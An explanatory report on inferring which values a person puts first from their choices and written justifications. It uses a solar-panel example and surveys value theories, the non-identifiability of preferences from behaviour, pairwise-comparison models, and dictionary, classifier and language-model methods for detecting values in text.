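# Inferring value preferences from the reasons people give in their own words

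## What is a value preference, and what counts as a justification?

Value preference estimation is the attempt to work out which values a particular person puts first from what they do, say or write. Psychologists have done this for decades with questionnaires. More recently, computer scientists have tried to do it with free text, especially the sentences where people explain their choices.

Two households might install the same solar panels for different reasons, one to cut its emissions and the other to cut its electricity bill. The panels alone don't reveal which household had which reason. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses solar panels to introduce this problem, noting that a buyer may have had sustainability, economic efficiency, both, or neither in mind. A household with neither in mind might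 want to depend less on its energy company.

A *value* is a general standard that a person uses to judge options, such as sustainability or economic efficiency. A household that cares about sustainability can apply that standard to its car, its holidays and its vote. Being in favour of solar panels is narrower, because it is an attitude to one kind of object. Most people hold many values, so they differ mostly in how they order them. A *value preference* is the relative importance a person gives to one value against another, and a *value ranking* is the person's values ordered by importance, with ties allowed. Two households may both care about the climate and about money but differ in which they put first.

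Liscio and colleagues define the ranking as a relation between pairs of values, where *a* ≽ *b* means that value *a* matters to the person at least as much as value *b*. If *b* ≽ *a* also holds, the two values tie; otherwise, *a* ranks strictly higher. The relation must be transitive (if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*) and total, which means that at least one of the two orderings holds for any two values. Liscio and colleagues concede that a person might find two values incomparable and refuse to rank them, but they assume totality for now because incomplete rankings are hard to combine fairly across people.

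Some researchers use numerical weights instead of a ranking, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work. Unlike a ranking, weights indicate how much of one value a person would give up for another. A household that weighs sustainability against cost at 0.6 to 0.4 has the same ranking as one that weighs them at 0.95 to 0.05, but the second would presumably pay much more for a greener panel.

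A *choice* is what a person picks from a set of options, such as a purchase or a way of dividing 100 points among energy policies in a survey. A *justification* is the free text in which the person says why they made that choice (papers also call it a motivation, an explanation or a rationale). It doesn't have to name a value. When a household explains why it bought solar panels, "We wanted to do our bit for the climate" comes close to naming one, while "The bills were getting silly" does not, though few readers would have trouble inferring one. "The subsidy was about to end" is also a justification, but it is much harder to infer a value from because it explains the timing and not why the household wanted panels at all. "They went up in March" is not a justification because it describes the choice without giving a reason for it.

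Liscio and colleagues expect justifications to reveal values because they follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". In his view, to value something is partly to treat considerations about it as reasons when they are relevant. Someone who values privacy, for example, will consider how a proposal affects their privacy. So if a person made a choice by weighing values, the values that influenced the choice should appear in the justification.

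That argument depends heavily on its "if". Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the most widely used theory of values, writes that values rarely have a conscious impact on everyday decisions, and that people become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value and damage another. Solar panels that cut both emissions and bills raise no such conflict, so their owner may never have weighed one value against another. On this account, we would learn more from a household that had to decide whether to pay extra for panels with a smaller carbon footprint.

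### General lists, and lists for one decision

To estimate what a person puts first, a researcher needs a list of the values in play. Two general lists dominate the literature.

The older one is Schwartz's. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey, sets out ten basic values and defines each by the goal behind it. Self-direction is independent thought and action. Security is the safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself. Universalism concerns the welfare of all people and of nature, while benevolence concerns only the welfare of people one deals with often. Power means status, and control over people and resources. The other five are achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and conformity.

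Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement sits across from benevolence, for example, because pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping others. He reports that this structure appeared in samples from 67 nations, although people within those samples ranked the values very differently. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory to distinguish 19 values, and researchers who label texts often use this longer list, as *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) does for political texts.

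The other list comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed to explain why moral codes differ so much between cultures yet share themes. It began with five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) used data from 25 populations to divide fairness into equality (everyone gets the same treatment) and proportionality (people get what their contribution has earned). The foundations are narrower than Schwartz's values. They are concerns that people bring to judgments of right and wrong, so they exclude pleasure and excitement, which Schwartz counts as values.

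Neither list fits the solar panel example very well. The household that wants to cut emissions fits easily under universalism, which includes protecting the environment, but the household that wants to cut its bills is harder to place. Schwartz puts wealth under power, but disliking a high electricity bill has little to do with wanting status or control. Security might fit if money is tight. None of the moral foundations obviously covers thrift.

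Lists drawn up for one decision avoid this trouble. For a Dutch municipality's survey on energy policy, Liscio and colleagues worked with five values that annotators had found in the residents' own texts:

- cost-effectiveness: money well spent, no waste
- nature and landscape, including the view of the horizon
- leadership: some person or organisation takes charge
- cooperation among residents, groups and organisations
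- self-determination: residents make and carry out their own decisions about renewable energy

The list now includes thrift. The second value also separates two concerns that universalism combines, since a resident may want clean energy and still object to wind turbines on the skyline. *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) argues that lists of this kind are necessary both for understanding human decisions and for building software agents that fit people's values. One reason is that priorities change with the setting. A person who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

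A ranking of topic-specific values such as "nature and landscape" and "leadership" cannot be compared directly with a ranking that someone else made for hospital policy. One remedy is to translate the specific values into a general list. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants selected and ranked values for particular situations, and a language model then assigned each value to the closest of Schwartz's ten. The instructions allowed only one answer per value, even where several were related. The model would have to assign "cost-effectiveness" to a single Schwartz value, such as power or security, which would bring back the ambiguity that the specific list had removed.

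### Three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps. *Identification* means finding which values are relevant to a decision, *estimation* means working out how each person ranks them, and *aggregation* means working out what ranking, if any, could represent the group. Later papers have largely kept this division. On the solar street, identification would produce a list that includes sustainability and cost-effectiveness, estimation would show that each household ranks a different one first, and aggregation would have to combine those rankings into a preference for the whole street.

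In the last step, a utilitarian rule picks the consensus closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule picks the one that stays as close as possible to the person furthest from it. When people fall into distinct camps, any single consensus may represent nobody, which is the problem *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) starts from. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) responds by estimating a separate ranking for each group. It also identifies a fourth task that the three steps leave out, value learning, which means working out from human examples how far a given decision serves a given value.

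This report is about the second step, estimating one person's value preferences, and that step depends heavily on the first. If the list for the solar street has no entry for self-determination, a household that wanted to be free of its energy company will be classed under some other value, however carefully anyone reads its answer. Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary citizen, Amber, whose estimated ranking looks very different from everyone else's. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether the system misread what she did or wrote, the list omits what she cares about, or she really is unusual.

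### Questionnaires, choices and justifications

An estimate can draw on three sources of evidence. They make different demands on the person, and each has its own gaps.

**Questionnaires** ask people about their values more or less directly. The Schwartz Value Survey has them rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz found this too long and abstract for general use, so he designed a second questionnaire around short portraits of people. For instance, respondents read that a woman likes to think up new ideas and do things her own way, then rate how much she is like them on a six-point scale. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how relevant various concerns are when respondents decide whether something is right or wrong, and how much they agree with a set of moral statements.

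Raw answers can mislead because some people give higher ratings than others overall. One respondent may rate universalism 5 and power 4 while another rates them 3 and 2, but both put universalism one point ahead. Schwartz therefore recommends correcting for each person's average answer, since it is the relative importance of values that bears on behaviour. Differences between cultures are harder to correct for. Atari and colleagues review evidence that Iranians and Americans answer the original moral foundations questionnaire in such different patterns that their raw scores are not comparable.

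Questionnaires do not record people's decisions. Liscio and colleagues object that direct questions often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not reflect actual behaviour. But Schwartz has evidence from studies in many countries that scores on his values were related in the expected ways to voting, consumer purchases, choice of occupation and environmental behaviour. In Finland and Israel, people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to how important they said their values were.

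These findings seem compatible. A score can separate greener from less green people on average without showing why one household bought panels. The underlying disagreement is about what to measure. Schwartz wants to measure priorities that hold across situations, and he treats sensitivity to circumstances as a defect. He cites a four-item survey in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was high. But someone advising on this year's energy policy may want to measure that sensitivity.

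**Choices** demand nothing beyond the decision itself, and often a record of them already exists. Real choices also cost something, which answers on a rating scale do not. But a choice comes without its reasons. Schwartz gives a good example from the same survey. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important goal for their country is presumably open-minded and tolerant, but might instead be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. To get from a choice to a value, the researcher has to assume which values count in favour of which option, and even then several rankings may fit the same choice equally well. (There is a formal proof that choices alone cannot settle the matter without further assumptions.)

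**Justifications** take more effort because people have to put a reason into words, and about a third of participants in the Dutch survey wrote nothing. The reasons people do write tie a value to a particular decision, unlike a questionnaire, and distinguish the two solar households, unlike the choice alone. But a justification rarely shows how much a value matters to the writer. A value that goes unmentioned may be unimportant to them, or so obvious that they saw no need to write it down. Someone also has to give the text a *value label*, which marks the value it expresses, and may choose the wrong one. People can also leave out their real reasons or be mistaken about them.

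Schwartz also warns that it is hazardous to infer people's basic priorities from their answers about specific issues, unless there are many answers from many areas of life, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. He had survey items in mind, but the warning applies to justifications too. A paragraph about why someone bought solar panels is evidence of what they put first in that decision, but much weaker evidence of how they would rank the same values at work or when voting.

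### Who wants the estimates

Value preferences are useful to policymakers who consult citizens, among others. A vote count shows which subsidy people prefer, but little about what they would accept in its place. If most households on the street bought panels to save money, cutting the subsidy will probably stop further sales. If most bought them to reduce emissions, some will go on buying, and they may also welcome a scheme for heat pumps. Liscio and colleagues note that value preferences tend to be stable over time, so a government that knows the trade-offs behind today's choices can use them for long-term plans and for similar decisions later. Policymakers need only the totals, but estimating preferences person by person lets the system ask people about any conflict between their choice and their justification.

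Developers of AI systems, by contrast, want the estimates so that they can fit a system's behaviour to the person who uses it. For example, an assistant that manages a household's energy may have to choose between running the washing machine when power is cheapest and running it when power is cleanest. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers, but *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* observes that this training combines the values and preferences of many people without stating what any of them are. A user could read and correct an explicit ranking of values.

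Both uses give people a motive to be less than fully honest. A citizen who knows that officials weigh reasons as well as votes may give the reasons officials like to hear. Liscio and colleagues warn that under an egalitarian rule, which gives most weight to the person furthest from the consensus, a single false report can significantly change the result for everyone. They also say that people should consent to having a system infer their values and should be able to dispute its conclusions.

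## Why can choices alone not settle what a person values?

A researcher who wants to know why a household bought solar panels can look at its other choices. The household probably bought them to reduce emissions if it also takes the train on holiday and pays extra for green electricity, or to lower its bills if it changes energy supplier every year to save a few euros. This method often works, but it relies on assumptions that are easy to miss because almost everyone shares them.

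Interpreting even very simple choices requires such assumptions. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied the binary dictator game, in which a player picks one of two payouts, each giving set amounts to the player and to someone else who has no say. They point out that a player might pick the same payout out of generosity, guilt, indifference or a wish to come out ahead. If a player who holds most of a fixed sum hands over a little more, the other person gains and the gap between them narrows, so nobody can tell from that choice alone whether the player was being kind or dislikes inequality.

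Well-designed options can help separate a person's motives. Suppose a player gets 3 whichever option they choose, but the other person gets 3 under one option and 5 under the other. A player who wants the other person to do well will choose the 5, and one who dislikes unequal outcomes will choose the 3. Stanley and colleagues drew each game's four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games and let them estimate a separate weight for each motive. Most people cared somewhat about a stranger's payoff but weighted their own roughly nine times more.

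To get those weights, they had to supply a formula for what people might care about and a rule for how people choose. They warn that if the formula has no term for altruism, concern for others will look like dislike of inequality. Their rule was that people usually pick the option they value more, and do so more reliably as the difference in value grows. Without such a rule, they could not have estimated the weights from people's choices.

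### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choices alone cannot settle what a person values when that person may be irrational. What people do depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann write as *p*(*R*) = *π*. The *reward function* *R* is a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The *planner* *p* covers everything about how the person decides, including biases and mistakes. The *policy* *π* is what the person would do in every possible situation.

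Armstrong and Mindermann then make the observer's task as easy as they can. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so that there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer only has to work backwards from *π* to *p* and *R*. For the solar household, all of these pairs fit:

- It wants lower emissions and is good at getting what it wants.
- It wants lower bills and is good at getting what it wants.
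- It wants nothing at all and acts out of fixed habit.
- It wants higher bills and always does the opposite of what would serve its wants.

The last two are absurd, but nothing the household does counts against them. In general, for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output *π*. Behaviour alone therefore puts no limit on what a person might want. A system acting for that person has no safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

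The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. This works for many learning problems. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, and a preference for simple curves usually gives sensible predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both. Anyone who has both can compute the policy by applying one to the other, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But three silly pairs come very close to that minimum, because a programmer could build each from the policy with a few extra lines:

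- a planner that always outputs *π*, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do anyway and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the rewards in the previous pair made negative

The second of these describes a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do. Under that description, a household that forgot to claim its subsidy wanted to go without it.

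Simplicity can't distinguish a person's real preferences from their opposite. Negating both the correct planner and the correct reward function leaves the behaviour the same, because the two minus signs cancel, and makes the program barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones, but only as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". They argue partly that a sensible planner would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it were false and the sensible pair were as simple as the silly ones, simplicity wouldn't single it out.

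The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct pair has a one-letter name. It also lets the planner be anything, which no working researcher would do. So it shows only that choices carry no information about wants until someone assumes something about how people decide. People often agree when they judge each other's wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

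Behaviour can also still be predicted, because every pair that fits the policy makes the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, observes that if two scientific theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. With preferences it does matter, because a system designed to help the household would lower the household's bills on one reading and raise them on another.

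Assumptions about how a person makes decisions reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the standard methods for inferring reward functions from behaviour, each of which assumes a particular way of deciding. Even with that assumption, several reward functions usually fit the behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best. A wrong assumption is more serious, and Skalse and Abate work out how far real behaviour can depart from each assumption before the inference goes wrong.

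Another approach is to learn how people decide from cases where what they want is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that did this with known reward functions. It is harder to see where such cases would come from when the aim is to infer a citizen's values.

### What comparisons can recover

Much of the preference data for AI assistants consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers usually fit a *Bradley–Terry model* to these marks. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that someone prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))). The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if *a*'s score is one point higher.

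Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, find that pairwise comparisons give a probability for each pair that one answer beats the other. Scores can reproduce these probabilities only if the probabilities fit together in a particular way, and even then, adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose raters prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, each time by 70 to 30. No scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then moves towards the closest probabilities that scores can reproduce. If raters saw each pair equally often, those probabilities are 50–50 for every pair, and anyone reading the scores would think the raters had no preferences.

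A 50–50 split is hard to interpret even when the scores fit perfectly. Imagine that a council asks every household on the solar street whether to subsidise panels or heat pumps, makes each one pick, and keeps the answers anonymous. Half pick panels. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that very different streets could produce this result. Every household might be wavering and might answer differently tomorrow. Half might firmly want panels and half firmly want heat pumps. Or nobody may have a preference, and they all picked at random because they had to. The council would want to treat these streets differently, but it could not tell which one it had, however many more anonymous answers it collected.

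Asking each household twice would reveal the firm split, because people would agree with themselves more often than with their neighbours, and offering a "no preference" box would reveal the indifference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two methods together are enough to recover both quantities, though they tested this only on simulated data. They also assume that a person's two answers are independent given their underlying preference, which seems optimistic for people who remember their first answer.

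Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two language models, one of which corrects a dangerous medical error while the other slightly improves two other answers. The correction is worth 100 units and each improvement 0.2, but the second model wins two comparisons out of three. They prove that no training method that uses comparisons alone can always find the model people would most prefer. Bradley–Terry scores, which infer strength of preference from how often people choose an answer, don't solve this. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious typo to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so fixing the typo and making the advice safe would get about the same score.

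Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 such judgments from five raters. A model trained on these judgments predicted held-out ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. However, the comparison model had not been trained on amounts of money, and the raters never had to pay. Applied to values, this method would give a set of weights rather than just a ranking. If a household would pay €500 more for greener panels, we know how much it wants them, but its reason might still be to impress the neighbours.

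### When a value and a surface feature coincide

A system that has learned which options people prefer still has to work out which value explains those preferences. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models do this. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned the value would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that learned the coincidence might recommend only family doctors.

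The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. Each prompt lists earlier choices by an imaginary user who always picks an AI agent with a certain value and a certain surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a formal agent that avoids harm over an informal agent that puts justice first. The test question then swaps the features, and the language model has to predict whether the user will pick an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal agent that puts justice first. The values came from six moral duties and five of Schwartz's basic values, and crowdworkers checked that the options expressed the intended values.

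Across nine models, predictions followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and every model did worse than chance. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%, apparently because the reasoning often focused on surface features. Varying the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the value and the surface feature coincided in every example. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer models may perform differently.

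The examples fit both readings equally well, so they don't show that 70% of the predictions were wrong. A user who has picked the formal agent 40 times may just like formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that the value is not always the reasonable prediction. They measured which assumption the models make when the choices fit both readings. The models matched options to values well when told which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from a pattern of choices. A person's written reason may supply the missing link between the choices and the value.

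### What a mention is worth

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite motives lead to the same choice. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand, and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he can beat her. She is rational in both cases. An observer who saw how she reached her decision could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what each step in her thinking represented. Researchers can't observe a household's thinking in this way, but they can ask its members for their reasons.

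We can use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how much a choice reveals about what a person values. Suppose that of 2,000 households, half put sustainability first and half put cost first, and that 10% of each group buy solar panels. That gives 100 buyers from each group, so a household that bought panels has a 50% chance of putting sustainability first, the same as a household picked at random. The purchase is uninformative because both groups are equally likely to make it.

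Suppose a researcher now asks the buyers why they made their choice, and 70% of those who put sustainability first mention it, as do 20% of the others. With 100 households in each group, 90 mention sustainability, and 70 of those 90 put it first. A mention therefore raises the probability that a household puts sustainability first from 50% to 70/90, or about 78%.

But buyers may also mention sustainability because it sounds good. Suppose half of all buyers would mention it whatever their priorities, and the rest behave as before. Then 85 of the first group mention it (50 regardless, plus 70% of the other 50), and so do 60 of the second. The probability that a buyer who mentions it belongs to the first group falls to 85/145, or about 59%.

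| How buyers talk | Mentions by sustainability-first buyers | Mentions by cost-first buyers | Chance of sustainability first after a mention | Chance after no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly openly | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 78% | 27% |
| Half mention it regardless | 85 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 59% | 27% |
| The first row reversed | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 22% | 73% |

Silence is just as informative in the second row as in the first, since the people who would mention sustainability whatever they value are never silent. In the third row, households that care most about the climate find it too obvious to mention, while those that care about money bring it up to look good, so a mention is evidence against sustainability being what a household values.

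Each row is a *speaker model*, an assumption about how a person with given preferences would choose their words. Researchers need one to infer numerical preferences from what people say. Counting mentions can rule out some speaker models. If 45% of buyers mention sustainability, and the researcher is right that half put it first, the second row is ruled out because it predicts 72.5%. But the first and third rows both predict 45%, so the count can't distinguish them. This is a milder version of the problem with the household, where putting a minus sign in front of both its wants and its way of deciding leaves its choices unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to speech as well, because speaking is a kind of behaviour.

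The problem is weaker than it was, however, because "We did it for the climate" has a conventional meaning, unlike a purchase. A researcher therefore has better grounds for dismissing the third row than for picking a motive from the panels alone. The researcher could also check the speaker model against a choice that separates the two values, such as whether to pay extra for panels with a smaller carbon footprint, though this requires an assumption about how households decide. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own accounts can settle the matter, citing evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their values.

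### Valuing as treating something as a reason

So far, words have been useful as evidence of an underlying preference. Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason provides a different argument for asking people for their reasons. Liscio and colleagues place him among the philosophers who hold that valuing involves both reason and emotion and is not a form of desiring. For instance, someone can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting those skills for themselves.

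If Scheffler is right, asking a household for its reasons is asking about part of what valuing is. His account also works as a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. The household that supposedly wants higher bills never treats a higher bill as a reason to do anything when it deliberates, so on Scheffler's view it doesn't value higher bills, whatever planner someone might invent for it. The researcher still has to trust the household's report of its deliberation, so this approach needs a speaker model too. Liscio and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's critique when they explain why they collect written motivations as well as choices.

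Schwartz's point that values rarely have a conscious impact on everyday decisions is also an objection to this argument. A household that stays on its supplier's default tariff may have weighed nothing, and will then have to come up with a reason if someone asks why. Experiments on self-explanation show that people can do this sincerely and still be wrong. Jonathan Haidt has argued that even moral choices rest on intuition, not reasoning. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge his view but answer that they are interested in valuing as a deliberative process that can support public participation and make it more legitimate, not in modelling how individuals make moral decisions.

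That answer is good enough for a council, which mainly needs to know what residents are prepared to endorse. The Dutch energy survey also gave people some chance to deliberate, since they had to divide 100 points among six policies before explaining their choices. The answer is less useful for predicting what a household will buy next, because whatever drove the first purchase may drive the next one too, whether or not the household mentions it. Scheffler's account is about what people are disposed to treat as a reason, and a household can have that disposition without having acted on it when it ordered the panels. Its explanation may still be a fair guide to what it values, even if it doesn't accurately describe why it bought them.

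## How does a system find values in free text?

Suppose a household on the solar street explains its purchase: "We didn't do it to save the planet, and it wasn't really about the money. I was just tired of the energy company deciding what we pay." Most readers would say the writer wanted independence, which is self-direction on Schwartz's list and self-determination on the Dutch municipality's. A program may struggle to infer this, because the writer mentions two other values only to reject them and never names the one that mattered.

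### Counting words

The oldest method uses a *value dictionary*, a list of words that experts have assigned to values. A program counts each value's words in a text and divides by the text's length. The Personal Values Dictionary, published in 2020, covers Schwartz's ten values, and similar dictionaries exist for the moral foundations.

The Personal Values Dictionary counts "money" towards power. Suppose it also counts "planet" towards universalism. Our 27-word justification then scores 1/27, or 3.7%, on both power and universalism, the two values the writer ruled out, and zero on self-direction. Adding "deciding" to the words for self-direction would give the right label here, but only by luck, because the energy company is the one deciding. A householder who was happy with the company deciding would get the same label.

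*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A pupil writes that they found some money and gave it to a police officer, and that a classmate's goal is to become a pilot. The dictionary counts "money" towards power and "goal" towards self-direction, although the pupil gave the money away and the goal is the classmate's. The pupil also hopes to do well in the next exam, which suggests achievement, but the dictionary misses this because none of its achievement words appear.

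Dictionaries need little computation, and anyone can check which word produced a label. Some of their errors may cancel out over hundreds of blog posts by the same person, but a two-sentence justification is too short for that.

### Training a classifier

A *trained classifier* learns from examples instead of a word list. Annotators read several thousand texts and mark the values in each. Researchers then adjust a language model such as BERT, which converts text into numbers, so that its output matches the annotators' labels as closely as possible. For a new text, the classifier gives a probability for each value and assigns every value whose probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. A text can therefore get several labels or none.

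The numbers depend on how words combine, so a classifier can learn that "we didn't do it to" changes the meaning of what follows. But it will only learn this if the annotators' labels reflect the difference, and often they don't. In *EAVIT*, for example, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) train their model to pick out the values that a text reflects or opposes, without distinguishing the two. That works for finding out what a debate is about, but not for estimating what someone puts first, because a classifier that labelled our household with universalism could be correct by that standard.

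The common distinction between attained and constrained values wouldn't help much either. The annotators of one large collection recorded which of the two each sentence portrayed, though *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) follows earlier work in merging them. In our justification, the writer cares about the household's self-direction because the energy company constrains it. We need to know whether the writer offers the value as a reason.

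The labels also depend on the threshold. If a classifier gives our justification a probability of 0.6 for universalism, 0.4 for power and 0.35 for self-direction, the household gets only the universalism label at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3 it gets all three, so the classifier finds the implied value but also adds a second false label.

Researchers usually score such results with the F1-score, which combines *precision* (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with *recall* (the share of correct labels that the system found). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If self-direction is the only correct label and the classifier assigns it and two other labels, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and the F1-score is 0.5.

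The ValueEval competitions, in which teams label the same texts, made value detection a standard problem in language research. The 2023 task used short arguments, each with a conclusion, a premise and a stance for or against. The best system combined several classifiers and scored 0.56 across 20 value categories. The 2024 task used single sentences from news articles and political manifestos, and the best English entry scored about 0.28.

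The 2024 task was harder, so that fall doesn't mean that the systems got worse. A sentence from a manifesto often depends on the sentences around it, and about half of the sentences expressed no value at all. Some values were also very rare, and the scoring gave each value equal weight however few sentences expressed it. A classifier trained on few examples of a value seldom gives it a probability above the usual threshold of 0.5. Yeste and Rosso raised an ordinary classifier's score from 0.282 to 0.315 by tuning only the threshold, and reached 0.332 by combining several classifiers. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) likewise reports larger gains from tuning thresholds (up to 0.05) than from combining models (up to 0.02).

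Classifiers also need thousands of labelled texts, which a council running a single survey won't have, and they lose accuracy on texts from a new domain.

### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can label texts without further training. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the text, the names of the values and usually a definition of each, and asks which values apply. Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, tried two prompts for the 2024 competition. In one, the model had to choose the best fit from a list of all 19 values. In the other, it had to judge one value at a time, returning 1 if the text related to that value and 0 if not.

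A current model should have little trouble with the word "didn't" in our justification, and will probably connect the complaint about the energy company with self-direction. But the result depends on the wording of the prompt. If it asks whether the text *relates* to protecting nature, "yes" is a fair answer, because the writer mentions the planet. To estimate a value preference, the prompt should ask which values the writer gives as reasons for the choice.

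Models also tend to find too many values. Zhu and colleagues report that when they asked about one value at a time, models answered "yes" more than 60% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 40%. With such a prompt, a model might also label our household with security, since the household presumably likes predictable bills. When all the definitions were in one prompt, models instead chose the values defined near the beginning and the end more often.

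EAVIT, Zhu and colleagues' system, avoids both problems by using a small language model to shorten the list of values GPT-4o has to consider. They trained the small model to name the values in a text and explain each choice, then ran it five times on every text. They accepted any value that came up in all five runs and dropped any that never came up. They asked GPT-4o to decide on the remaining uncertain values, about three out of 20 on average, and gave it only those values' definitions. On the 2023 competition's test set, EAVIT scored 0.69, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with all the definitions in one prompt and 0.58 for GPT-4o reasoning about each value separately. It also used less than a fifth as much text as the single long prompt.

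High scores from prompting can be misleading, however. Mishra and Morren first tested their prompts on a selection in which about half the sentences expressed the value in question. GPT-3.5, given a few examples, scored 0.63 on this selection but 0.23 on the real test set, where a simple classifier scored 0.24. Mishra and Morren suspect that the two sets differed in their mix of values and words.

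A value's rarity alone can cause a fall of that size. Suppose a system finds 70% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly flags 30% of those that don't. If 500 out of 1,000 sentences express the value, the system makes 350 correct and 150 false labels, and its F1-score is 0.70. If only 50 do, it makes 35 correct and 285 false labels, and its score drops to 0.19, even though its error rates are the same. In a survey where few residents care about leadership, most of the system's "leadership" labels would therefore be false, even if it did well on a balanced test.

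### Scoring support and opposition

Ye and colleagues' method, *Generative Psychometrics for Values*, goes further than labelling because it estimates a person's values from everything they have written. A language model first breaks the text into *perceptions*, short statements that make sense by themselves. For our household, these might be "Did not buy solar panels to protect the environment", "Did not buy solar panels to save money" and "Resents the energy company's control over what the household pays".

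A second model, trained for the purpose, then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. If the model gives the statement about the energy company a 90% chance of supporting self-direction and a 5% chance of opposing it, the score is 0.85. The person's overall score for a value is the average score of all the statements relevant to it.

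This is better than a label that treats support and opposition alike, but a model could still misclassify the household's first two statements. Someone can buy panels for other reasons without being against protecting the planet. The correct label is "neutral" or "not relevant", and "opposes" would give the household a negative score for a value it may well hold.

Ye and colleagues found that their model judged relevance correctly for 90% of test statements, and support or opposition for 91.5%. These statements came from psychological questionnaires and were each written to express one value clearly, so residents' own sentences would probably be harder to judge. The researchers also applied the method to 791 blogs and compared the results with the Personal Values Dictionary. Scores for the same broad group of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0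 none. Correlations this close to zero mean the two methods can hardly be measuring the same thing, though Ye and colleagues count them in their method's favour because they are positive. The low correlations may come from errors in the dictionary, but to tell which method is right we would need to know what the bloggers themselves said they valued.

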